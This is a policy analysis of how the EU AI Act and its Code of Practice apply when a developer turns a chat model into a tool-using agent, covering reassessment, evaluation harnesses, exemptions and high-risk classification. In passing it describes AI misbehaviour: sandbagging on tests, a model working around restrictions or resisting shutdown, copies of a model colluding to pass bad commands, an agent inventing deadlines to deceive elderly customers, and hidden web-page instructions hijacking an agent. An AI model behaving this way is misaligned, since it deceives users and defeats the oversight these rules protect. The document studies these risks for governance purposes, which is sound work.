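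The argument for an assessment before launch begins with the glossary, which treats a version of M with a browser and a command line as different from one without them. Adding the tools therefore changes what D offers as M. Measure 7.6 also lists access to additional tools alongside further training, which is clearly a change to a model, as ways in which a model's capabilities or affordances can change. Under another recital, signatories agree to interpret the chapter in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and an assessment two months after the agent's launch would do little to prevent an attack in the first week.

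However, Measure 7.6 has a separate example for changes in a model's use and its integration into AI systems, which would be partly redundant if every new scaffold already counted as a change to the model. The rule on deliberate changes refers to a change "to a model", and the recital on context says that the chapter is not relevant to AI systems. In ordinary usage, a developer that writes new software around fixed weights has changed its product but not the model. The glossary's definition varies with context and does not settle the question.

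The rule applies only to changes that materially undermine the justification. This weakens an objection D might raise, that it releases new tools every week and could not spend a month on testing each time. Adding a calculator or a calendar would normally leave the justification as it was.

The wording of the more generous deadline also counts against D. A signatory has a reasonable time from when it "becomes aware" of the grounds, and the Code's example is a signatory that discovers them during its continuous assessment. That language suits an incident, a new jailbreak or a customer's unexpected use of the model better than it suits an agent D built itself. The examples also cover changes that "will" happen, so D's time would start when it knew what it was going to launch, perhaps in March or April. By June, a reasonable time may already have passed.

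Measure 4.2 supports the same conclusion. Signatories may proceed with the development, marketing or use of a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If D has good reason to think that its January determination no longer holds for the agent, it is hard to see which determination it could rely on at launch. D could argue that an undermined justification does not prove that the risk is unacceptable, and that the January determination stands until D replaces it. That argument is possible but not very strong, because Measure 4.2 also requires a signatory to act before proceeding if it can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon stop being acceptable.

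The better reading is that D must finish the process before it launches its own agent if the agent materially undermines the January justification. "Deliberate" would then distinguish changes that a developer chooses from events that happen to it. CSET similarly says that developers must complete the full process whenever they make major deployment decisions, such as before releasing a new model or "ahead of a significant update of an existing one". Launching an agent is clearly a major deployment decision, although CSET does not discuss whether a scaffold alone counts as an update of a model.

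No official guidance settles this question. The European Commission's answer on agents cites several parts of the Code that deal with agentic use, including the lists of capabilities and affordances and the rules on testing, but not Measure 7.6. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Code's chairs and vice-chairs asked the AI Office to explain on an ongoing basis how to comply in light of new developments. Signatories have agreed to interpret the chapter in accordance with any AI Office guidance, so a short note from the office could largely resolve the question for them.

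### Case 1: the June agent

The agent's tools and hours of unsupervised work change M's affordances and use, and probably undermine the January justification for accepting the risks of cyber offence and loss of control. D should therefore run the full process on those risks, keep whatever is still valid from January, and update the Report with a changelog of what changed and why. D must finish this before the launch, on the better reading of the rule on deliberate changes.

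If M turns out to be too capable of attacking servers without supervision, D can restrict the agent and reassess the risks with the restrictions in place, rather than delay or cancel the release. For example, D can block certain commands, require approval for actions outside the user's own accounts, or offer the agent only to vetted customers at first.

D's best defence is that its January work already covered the agent. The Code requires signatories to test a model under conditions that match its planned uses, including the tools they intend to give it. If D was already planning the agent in January, it should have tested M with something like the June scaffold, and a launch within what those tests covered might need no fresh assessment. If D had no such plans, its January tests probably did not cover the agent, and D would have trouble using this defence.

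The AI Office could not yet fine D in June, but the European Commission says that from 2 August 2026 it will fine providers that do not fully comply with their duties, including duties that began earlier. If D had still not updated its Report by August, having launched the agent two months before enforcement began would not excuse it.

### Case 2: the September version

In September, D releases a version of M with further training on agent tasks. The ambiguity over scaffolds does not apply here, because training changes the weights and is one of the Code's examples. If the change materially undermines the justification, D must complete the full process and update the Report before the release.

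D still has to decide whether the change is material. It trained M to be better at agent tasks, so M may well improve considerably, but it might also become only slightly faster at work it could already do. D has to consider M's propensities as well as its capabilities. Reinforcement learning rewards M for finishing tasks, so M might become more inclined to work around restrictions, even if its score on simulated attacks stays the same.

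D must compare each new version with its latest Report, not with its latest product. If D updated the Report in June, it only has to compare the September version with the agent it assessed then. If D decided in June that no update was necessary, the baseline is still the January chatbot, and D must count the effects of the scaffold and the training together. Several small changes can therefore add up to a material one, even if none is material alone. Without this rule, a developer could avoid the full process indefinitely by releasing its improvements in small pieces.

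### Where D's judgement decides

D makes most of the important decisions itself. It sets the trigger points for light evaluations, writes the justification and the conditions that would invalidate it, chooses the level of risk it will accept, and judges whether a change is material. This is partly unavoidable, since D knows M far better than anyone else and no regulator could set a sensible test score in advance for every model. The "reasonable grounds to believe" standard limits D's freedom, because the AI Office can look at the evidence D had, whatever D says it believed.

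The AI Office may have trouble finding out, however. When D updates its Report, the AI Office gets the whole document, normally without redactions. When D decides that an update is unnecessary, the Code does not require it to send anything until the next six-monthly update. D must keep track of its key decisions on risk and show them to the AI Office on request, but the AI Office would have to notice the agent and ask. A gradual reduction in the number of approval prompts would be harder to notice than an agent launched with a press release.

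### If D had not signed

If D had refused to sign the Code, as Meta did, it would still have to comply with Article 55 but not with Measure 7.6, and it could use another method to decide when to reassess M. According to the European Commission, D would have to tell the AI Office what measures it had taken and explain how they ensured compliance, for instance with a gap analysis comparing them with the Code. A company with no rule for reassessing models when it gives them new tools would have to explain why its approach was adequate.

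Companies that don't sign the Code can also expect more requests for information and for access to their models, because the Commission thinks the AI Office will know less about how they comply. It specifically expects to need more detail about modifications made throughout a model's life. For signatories, it will focus on whether they follow the Code, and it may treat their commitments as a mitigating factor when it sets a fine, which can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If D refused to sign, it would avoid the Code's deadlines but would still have to defend its decision to rely on the January assessment when launching the agent.

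## How must a model be tested as an agent, and when can an earlier assessment be reused?

Under the Code of Practice, D had to test M in January with the kinds of scaffold it planned to sell and the kinds capable attackers could build. If it did, it can reuse most of the results for the June agent, but if it tested M only as a chatbot, it has to redo much of the work. The Code also has an exemption for models that are no riskier than one the developer has already assessed, but the June agent probably doesn't qualify for it on cyber offence and loss of control.

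### Being able to use tools and having them

Appendix 1.3 to the Code's safety and security chapter sorts possible sources of systemic risk into three groups: capabilities; propensities; and affordances and other contextual factors. Capabilities include a model's abilities to use tools (including operating a computer), operate autonomously, and evade human oversight. The third group includes the model's access to tools and the level of oversight that people actually exercise.

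D can measure a capability before it gives customers the matching affordance. In January, its engineers could have connected M to a command line on a sealed-off computer, let it work for eight hours, and recorded how far it got with a simulated attack, even if D was only planning to sell a chatbot. The June launch didn't change that ability, but it gave M real command lines to use it on.

Cyber offence and loss of control, two of the four risks that every signatory must assess, depend heavily on both. Under Appendix 1.4, cyber offence means enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by automating how attackers find vulnerabilities, write exploits or carry out attacks. An agent with a command line could do all three. Customers could also run many agents in parallel, which Appendix 1.3 lists as a separate possible source of risk.

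Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. As a chatbot, M probably could not resist a shutdown, because it does nothing until the user sends a message. The June agent can work for hours between checks, and its credentials would let it copy files to another account. M's propensities, such as any tendency to work around restrictions that hinder a task, therefore matter more in the agent than in the chatbot.

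Appendix 1.3 also lists interactions with other AI as a source of risk, along with a model's propensity to collude with other AI or fail to coordinate with it. Suppose D's agent splits a long task among several copies of M and has one copy approve the commands that another proposes. If D relies on the approving copy as a safeguard, it should test how often one copy of M lets through a bad command from another, which tests of a single chatbot would not show.

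### What the tests must match

A model given poor instructions, too little time or clumsy tools will score below its real ability, which evaluators call under-elicitation. It may also do badly on purpose, which they call sandbagging. Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to minimise both with state-of-the-art methods, such as adjusting the scaffold, tools, computing power and prompts, or fine-tuning the model for the test. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares Appendix 3.2 with what eight developers report. It gives the examples of flexible token limits in cyber tests (a token is a word or part of a word) and "pass@5" scoring, which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds.

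The appendix sets two minimum standards. The first requires D to match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model in the relevant risk scenario. The Code's rules on protecting model weights describe serious non-state attackers as roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Those rules serve a different purpose, but they suggest how capable an attacker D should assume. Such a group could write a scaffold with a command line in an afternoon and connect it to M through D's programming interface. D therefore has to test M as an agent even if it never intends to sell one.

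Second, the tests must at minimum match the model's expected use, with equivalent scaffolding or tool access. D must look at the AI systems it has planned or considered for M. A prototype agent that D's product team was discussing in January would count, even if D had not yet decided to launch it. D must also look at systems that companies already build on similar models, if it knows of them and cannot rule out a similar use of M. Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, were available before January 2026, so D would have struggled to claim it had no reason to test M with a command line.

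The better reading is that similarity concerns the underlying models, and that D must then consider how people use them. D might object that the Code's glossary defines a similar model as one with materially similar capabilities, propensities and affordances, so a rival's model with a command line is not similar to a chat-only M. But the rule exists to cover scaffolds that a signatory hasn't yet planned for, and it would almost never do so if the two models already had to have the same tools.

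Turning a chat test into an agent test can be fairly simple. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise by the European Commission and government institutes from eight countries. For the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, the participants took harmful requests from existing benchmarks, changed wording such as "write instructions to do x" to "do x", and gave the model tools for doing it. The tools only simulated their effects, which prevented real harm but made the tests less realistic. The participants treated the exercise mainly as a way to learn how to test agents.

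The Code requires evaluations to have external validity, so they must be realistic enough that their results are a usable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. D can show this by, for example, documenting how its test environment differs from the real one. Appendix 3.4 also requires that D's evaluators have enough computing power for long runs and repeated attempts, enough engineering time to find bugs that lower the scores, and access to the version of M with the fewest safeguards.

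The AI Office can check much of this later in M's Model Report. The report must explain D's assumptions about how AI systems would use M, how D elicited M's abilities, and how the scores varied between versions and test settings. It must also include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, which will show whether D tested M only by asking it questions.

### How much does the scaffold change the results?

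The Code doesn't define "equivalent" scaffolding, so D has to judge how closely its January scaffold must resemble the June one. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, showed how much the details can matter. Its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the same model's results with two different harnesses on puzzle games whose rules the player must work out without instructions.

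| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. These features preserve Astra's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and compress long conversations. With the adapter, Astra's best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%, and the better run cost less. The gain apparently came from better memory, without any new tool for acting on the puzzles.

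OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar effect in July for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had an interest in showing that the official score was too low, but ARC Prize's own measurements of Astra make the claim credible.

These results are from puzzles with fixed rules and definite goals, which ARC Prize says do not represent the complexity of the real world. A gain of 37 points on them doesn't mean that M would gain 37 points on simulated cyberattacks. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms. The Code defines elicitation as trying to measure the full range of abilities that a model can likely attain, which calls for the better harness.

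Coding tests are closer to what D's agent would do, and they show differences of very different sizes:

- On SWE-bench Pro, which asks models to solve problems in real software projects, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standardised scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026).
- On a benchmark of mobile software, the same model scored 2% with one coding harness and 12% with another. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) calls this a sixfold difference, but the test had only 50 tasks, so it was a difference between one success and six.
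- *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites a comparison of six harnesses in which one lightweight model's results differed by up to 44 points.

Stronger models may depend less on their harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports that the older GPT-4o scored between 23.2% and 38.8% on a similar benchmark depending on the harness, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. Part of that narrower range probably reflects the difference between the two Claude models. However, *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* cites a comparison of ten models in which more capable models gained less from a better harness on bug fixing but more on open-ended work. The work that customers would leave an agent to do for hours is more like the open-ended work.

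The best evidence that D may not need to worry about every change comes from METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI models work autonomously. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's general scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their own models. Claude Code did better than METR's simple loop in 50.7% of random resamplings of the data for Opus 4.5, and Codex did better than METR's scaffold in only 14.5% for GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant, and giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

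METR also notes that its versions of the two products were rough and that companies design the products for users who check in on the work. METR's own scaffolds already let models take actions over many steps, so it was comparing two kinds of agent. The comparison suggests that D could replace one good scaffold with another without starting its assessment again. It didn't test a move from a chatbot to an agent, which is the change D made in June.

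In cyber tests, the budget can matter as well as the scaffold. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) replayed completed attempts at Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, to estimate how they would have done with smaller computing budgets, and found that success rose with spending. The replays may exaggerate the effect, because an agent that knew it had less money might have worked differently. A test of defensive security work showed no steady rise in success with spending. *Cochise* (2026), which describes a harness for testing network defences by attacking them, reports that simple harnesses may be enough for frontier models but smaller models do better with more structure. D should therefore worry less about elaborate software around M than about whether the January runs were long enough.

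A scaffold can also change how safely a model behaves. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) gave office agents a series of harmless tasks with a risky request hidden among them. GPT-5.3 Codex left files in an unsafe state in 23.1% of cases with the researchers' own scaffold and 3.8% with OpenAI's Codex. With Codex, however, the model also rarely completed the harmless edits, so the lower rate may not mean it behaved more safely. Three other models' results barely changed between scaffolds, although the researchers ran each scenario only once, so small differences could be chance. If D's January scaffold kept M from completing tasks, a low rate of harmful actions would be poor evidence about the June agent.

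D can settle much of this by running a sample of the January tasks with both scaffolds, since it still has M's January weights. If the scores are about the same, the full January results probably still hold. If M does much better with the June scaffold, the January results probably understate what it can do, and D learns this before its customers do.

### Reusing the January results in Case 1

How much of January's work D can keep for the June agent depends mainly on how it tested M.

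| How D tested M in January | What D can probably reuse | What D still has to test |
|---|---|---|
| With a browser and command line, for hours at a time | Capability results for cyber offence and loss of control | Safeguards in the new product; behaviour with users' saved credentials |
| With a command line, but in short runs | Some cyber results, after a check with the new scaffold | Long attacks and long unsupervised tasks |
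| Through a chat window only | Results that hardly depend on tools | Most tests for cyber offence and loss of control |

Even in the first row, D still has some testing to do. Appendix 3.3 requires D to test any safeguards it relies on to call a risk acceptable, including against people who try to get around them. A January test showing that M's chat filter blocks requests for malware wouldn't show whether the agent's command filter blocks a harmful command that M has split into five harmless-looking ones. D would also need to test how M behaves with access to someone's email and bank account, unless the January tests included such accounts.

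In the third row, if D was already planning the agent in January or knew of such agents on similar models, it would also have to explain why the January assessment left them out, which is a bigger problem than the extra work.

### The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models

Appendix 2 lets signatories do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025), the founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, gives the example of a company that trains a large model and two smaller ones together. The company can put most of its effort into the largest model if it can show that model is safe and applies similar safeguards to the others.

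Case 1 is very different because D has the same model with more freedom to act. But Appendix 2 isn't limited to smaller models, and it compares individual versions, so D can try to treat the June version of M as similarly safe to the January version.

The January version can serve as what the Code calls a safe reference model if D completed the full process, found the risks acceptable and sent the AI Office its Model Report. D must also know enough about the model, which the Code assumes for a company's own models, and must have no other reason to think that its risks are unacceptable. The June version then has to meet three conditions, which D checks separately for each systemic risk:

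1. D does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the risk could come about.
2. The new version scores no higher than the old one on lightweight benchmarks of its general abilities and of abilities relevant to the risk. D can ignore minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
3. D knows of no differences in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that it could expect to raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

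The third condition leaves out affordances. Elsewhere the Code usually lists them with capabilities and propensities, including in the rule on updating Model Reports and in Appendix 2's description of what D must know about the reference model. D could argue that the omission is deliberate, and that new tools do not count under this condition as long as M's capabilities, propensities and safeguards stay the same.

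This argument probably fails because of the second half of the condition. A command line, saved credentials and hours without supervision are reasonable grounds to believe that the risk of a cyberattack has risen, even if the first half doesn't mention them. D's chat safeguards may also work less well in the agent, which would be a difference in safeguards. The drafters may have left tools out of the first half because they were thinking of smaller sibling models, which usually come with much the same tools as the large one.

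The second condition gives little protection because its result depends on how D runs the benchmarks. If D tests both versions with the June scaffold, the scores will be identical apart from chance, since the weights are identical. The June version then passes, even if nobody had considered those scores when D accepted M's risks in January. If D instead compares the June agent with its old chatbot scores, the agent may score much higher and therefore fail. Such comparisons easily go wrong. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses.

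The first condition is therefore the most important for Case 1. In January, D's cyberattack scenario might have been that a criminal asks the chatbot for help and then carries out the attack. In June, D also has to consider that the agent could carry out the attack itself, or that hidden instructions on a web page could cause it to misuse a customer's credentials. These scenarios are materially different, so the exemption does not apply unless D had already included them in January. For help with chemical or biological weapons, D may have a better case for the exemption if its tests show that a browser and a command line add little to what the chatbot could already provide.

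Meeting the conditions would spare D several things:

- independent external evaluators would not have to test M for the risk in question
- D would not have to give such evaluators free access to M after its release
- D would not have to publish a summary of M's Model Report
- D could skip the six-monthly update of the Report, provided that M qualified for every identified risk

D would still have to identify the risks, run the benchmarks and justify its use of the exemption to the AI Office. Appendix 2 refers to parts of the full process that a signatory may have "reduced" but doesn't list them, so D might also be able to shorten some of its own tests. If the January version later stopped being a safe reference model, for example because an incident showed that its risks were not acceptable, D would have six months to find another one or complete the work it had skipped.

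METR reused earlier results more carefully in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had previously concluded that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves and operating on their own. METR relied on that conclusion for the new model after finding "no risk-critical changes to affordances, architectures or training incentives", and it also measured the new model's time horizon. METR was not applying Appendix 2, and OpenAI had the right to approve what it published. But METR's check explicitly covered affordances, so the June version of M would have needed a new analysis under it.

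### Safety margins and what D learns after the launch

Even good tests will miss some of what a model can do. The safety margin that Measure 4.1 requires must therefore allow for under-elicitation, the accuracy of similar past assessments, later gains in capability, and safeguards that fail or that people bypass.

In the earlier example, M completed 15% of a set of simulated attacks in January. Changing two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. If a better scaffold did the same for M, its score would rise to 45%, above the 40% that D had promised to stay below. ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzles, not cyberattacks, so D should base its margin on its own tests with several scaffolds rather than on this figure. But if M's score did rise to 45% in June, D would know that its January estimate was too low by a factor of three, and should allow for errors of that size next time.

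The margin covers scaffolds that D can't foresee. D must still test any scaffold it already plans to sell, because Appendix 3.2 requires those tests separately.

D must also decide what its limits measure. Measure 4.1 requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers in terms of a model's capabilities, with at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. If D had tested M thoroughly in January, with a command line and long runs, launching the agent wouldn't change M's capability score. M would stay in the same tier even though it had become more likely to cause harm. The Code allows D to add other metrics to its tiers, such as estimates of how likely and how severe the harm would be. A developer that sells agents has good reason to add them, because those estimates can rise when a model gets new tools.

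Under Measure 3.5, D must monitor M inside its own products. D can do this by, for example, collecting user feedback, paying people who find flaws, logging M's inputs and outputs in ways that protect privacy, and monitoring reasoning that users cannot see. For the June agent, the most useful records would include how many actions M takes between approvals, which commands the scaffold blocks, and which tools customers connect. If customers start approving everything automatically, M has more autonomy than D tested, and D needs to consider whether its justification still holds. The same records may later help D report an incident.

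Unless the exemption applies, for each risk D must also give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of M on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. From June, the version most capable of cyberattacks is probably the one with the command line, so access to the chatbot alone would not be enough. D must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

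## What rules apply to the agent product itself in the EU?

D's duties for its agent as an AI system depend mostly on what the agent is for. The Act bans a short list of practices for every AI system, and the system's provider must usually make sure people know they are dealing with AI. Much heavier rules cover high-risk uses such as recruitment, but they don't begin until December 2027. Under draft guidance from the European Commission, a general agent like D's would count as high-risk unless D clearly ruled those uses out.

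### Banned practices

Article 5 of the AI Act has banned certain practices since 2 February 2025, whatever model a system runs on. In its answer on agents, the European Commission says two of these bans are particularly relevant. One covers manipulative or deceptive techniques that lead people into decisions they would not otherwise have made. The other covers exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both apply only if the practice causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

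D can breach these bans unintentionally, because they also cover systems that merely have the prohibited effect. For example, a subscription business might tell D's agent to reduce cancellations, and the agent might invent deadlines in emails to confused elderly customers, though nobody asked it to deceive anyone. The Commission says that compliance may require safeguards in an agent's design and development. D already has to assess M for harmful manipulation under the Code of Practice, so it could repeat those tests after giving M a sales target and an email account.

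The Digital Omnibus, published as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adds two bans from 2 December 2026, one on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material and one on those that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaches the bans if it intends its system to generate such material. It also breaches them if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards.

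If M outputs only text, D's chatbot cannot make images, but an agent whose scaffold includes a command line could download a free image generator and run it. The regulation does not settle whether the agent or the downloaded program would then be generating the image. However, its test includes a system's capabilities and functionalities, which D's scaffold supplies. D would be unwise to rely on the distinction between the agent and the program, since fines for breaching Article 5 can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

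### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of systems designed to interact directly with people must make sure those people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious from the context (Lexology, *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations*, 2026).

A chatbot's user nearly always knows they are dealing with an AI, but people who never chose to use the product may not. D's agent has its user's saved credentials, so it can email the user's landlord or argue with a shop's customer service staff under the user's name. On the wording of Article 50, the landlord is also interacting directly with an AI system, yet nothing in an email from the tenant's usual address shows this. D therefore probably has to build a disclosure into messages that the agent sends by itself. If the user reads each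 draft and presses "send", the agent is closer to a word processor and the case for disclosure is weaker.

The European Commission approved the content of its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) on 20 July, 13 days before the transparency duties began. According to *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026), a summary by the law firm William Fry, Article 50 governs how chatbots and AI agents identify themselves, among other things. The guidelines are not binding, but Faegre Drinker (2026), another law firm, expects national authorities to use them as their main reference.

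Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way. Systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 have until 2 December to add the marking. D's June agent gets this extra time, although from August D still had to tell people that they were dealing with AI. The September release may not get it. The Commission's rule that a provider's further work never creates a new model applies only to models, so D cannot assume that an agent running on the September weights is still the June system. D could avoid the question by marking that agent's output from the first day. Faegre Drinker puts the maximum fine for breaching Article 50 at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

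### How a general agent becomes high-risk

An AI system can count as high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the product needs a third-party safety assessment. Article 6(2) covers AI intended for the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The Omnibus moved the start of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

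Neither test depends on how autonomous the system is. D's agent could empty a customer's bank account by mistake and still not be high-risk, while a program that only marks exam papers is high-risk because marking exams is an Annex III use.

The classification depends on a system's "intended purpose", which Article 3(12) defines as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. This test is awkward for an agent that can do almost anything on a computer. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says organisations regularly ask whether tools such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT are automatically high-risk because people could use them for anything.

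The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* of 19 May 2026 address systems that providers present as broadly applicable. Under paragraph 12, such a system's intended purpose includes high-risk uses if the provider does not consistently limit its use or exclude those uses, particularly if they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote it. Any limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all of the provider's materials.

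If D advertises its agent as able to "do any task you do at a computer" and says nothing about high-risk uses, the agent is high-risk under the draft. It is still high-risk if D bans recruitment in its terms but keeps a video on its home page in which the agent turns 300 CVs into a shortlist of ten. D can keep the agent out of the category by excluding all the Annex III uses, repeating the exclusion in its documentation and advertising, and taking down the video.

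D could point out that paragraph 10 of the draft separates a system's intended purpose from its reasonably foreseeable misuse, which by definition falls outside that purpose. Paragraph 12 then uses foreseeability as a reason to bring unmentioned uses inside the purpose. D could argue that Article 3(12) depends on what a provider specifies, so a use the provider never mentions is not included. The better answer is that "any task" is a specification, and it includes sorting CVs. D's argument would be stronger for an agent with a vague description than for one whose developer advertises that it can do any task.

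A general agent that became high-risk this way would have to meet the requirements for every Annex III use its provider had not excluded, from credit scoring to exam marking. Few developers would choose that, so paragraph 12 will probably lead them to write careful exclusions. A customer who ignores those exclusions may take on the provider's duties.

Under the draft, when a system made of several parts is classified, "the combined configuration is treated as a single AI system", as quoted by Enzai (2026), a company that sells AI governance software. The same rule applies to agents that work together through linked actions, if those actions jointly serve an intended high-risk purpose. A provider therefore cannot avoid the high-risk category by dividing a job among agents that each do something harmless. Freshfields notes a limited exception for genuinely separable parts that do only procedural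 or preparatory work and do not contribute to the high-risk purpose.

These guidelines are still a draft. The Commission extended its consultation by a month, to 23 July 2026. According to Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance software company, the Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of 2026, but it did not appear to have done so by early December. The final version won't be binding either, but national authorities will probably start from it, and a provider that disagrees with it should have written reasons ready.

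### An agent that sorts job applications

Suppose D sells a version of its agent to employers. The agent opens the recruitment inbox, extracts each applicant's experience, scores the applicant against the job description, sends the ten highest-scoring applicants to a manager, and emails rejections to everyone else.

Annex III lists systems intended for recruitment, including those that analyse and filter job applications, so this agent is high-risk. If D divided the work among three copies of M, with one reading, one scoring and one writing emails, they would still form one system under the draft. Having the manager make the final choice doesn't change the classification either. The law firm Arthur Cox (2026) explains that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose or area of use, and that the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes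 draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (2026) says a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences employment decisions, even when a person makes them.

Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task, but it never exempts systems that profile people. EU data protection law defines profiling as using automated processing to evaluate personal aspects such as someone's performance at work, and scoring applicants is a clear example. An agent that only renamed attachments and filed them by vacancy might qualify, but D would have to document why the exemption applies before launch and register the agent in an EU database. A separate tool that books interview rooms might fall outside the high-risk system altogether.

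As the provider of a high-risk system, D would need a risk management process, suitable data, technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for employers, human oversight, and adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. D would assess its own compliance, since only biometric systems on the Annex III list currently need an outside assessor.

Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply has to comply only if its design changes significantly after that date. If D launched the recruitment agent in early 2027 and never significantly changed its design, D could keep selling it to private employers without meeting any of these requirements. Providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. But developers usually update their agents, and replacing M with a stronger model in 2028, or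 letting the agent reject applicants without asking the manager, would probably be a significant change.

### Oversight of an agent that acts quickly

Gardhouse and Oueslati identify five areas where the Act's rules fit agents badly: performance, misuse, privacy, equity and oversight. Their criticism of the oversight rules is the easiest to test on the recruitment agent.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can do, override or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Gardhouse and Oueslati object that an agent may act faster than anyone can follow, may do things that nobody can undo, such as placing orders or making payments, and may have no clearly defined safe state.

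An agent that takes one action every two seconds takes 10,800 actions in six hours. A person who spent 15 seconds checking each one would need 45 hours. If the manager notices after five minutes that the agent is rejecting every applicant with a foreign degree, the stop button prevents further rejections but does not recall the emails already sent, which could number 150.

D can design around much of this. It could hold rejections in a queue for a day, so that stopping the agent also stops the emails. It could require approval only for actions that are hard to undo, or pause the agent whenever its rejection rate jumps. Article 14 requires oversight measures to match a system's risks and level of autonomy, and lets the provider build them into the system. An agent that sends 150 irreversible emails before anyone can react would probably fail this requirement, so Article 14 can apply sensibly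 to agents.

The objection is stronger when the product is meant to act immediately. An agent that defends a power grid against an intruder cannot wait a day, and disconnecting it halfway through may be more dangerous than letting it finish.

Gardhouse and Oueslati also say that Article 14 treats oversight mainly as a matter of human attention and neglects technical infrastructure such as anomaly detection and automated logging. This criticism is only partly fair, because Article 12 separately requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and Article 14 requires that overseers be able to detect anomalies. But the Act doesn't specify what an agent's log should contain. A record of each command, the model's stated reason for it and its result would be much more useful to the manager than a record of the emails sent.

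### Accuracy, misuse and risk management

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, and requires providers to state the systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. Gardhouse and Oueslati argue that accuracy assumes there is a correct answer, and that many agents' tasks don't have one. Their example is allocating housing assistance while balancing speed, fairness and fraud prevention.

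Recruitment has both kinds of task. Whether the agent read an applicant's years of experience correctly is a factual question, but experienced recruiters would disagree about which ten applicants are best, and their past choices may be biased. D can measure and report how accurately the agent reads experience, but that figure could mislead employers because errors accumulate over the steps of a task. An agent that gets each of six steps right 99% of the time would make a mistake with about 59 in every 1,000 applicants, assuming independent errors. D should therefore measure accuracy for the whole task. For the shortlist, it could report how often the agent ranks two equally qualified applicants differently.

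Article 15 also requires robustness, meaning that a system keeps working properly despite errors and unexpected conditions. Gardhouse and Oueslati think the Act interprets this too narrowly because it emphasizes technical redundancy, such as backups, while an agent may drift gradually from its objective or break down only after long use in the real world. The article is somewhat broader than they suggest, since it covers errors that arise from a system's interaction with people or other systems and mentions redundancy as one way to achieve robustness. But it gives no method for detecting slow drift, and a test of 20 applications would not reveal that the agent's standards change after 2,000.

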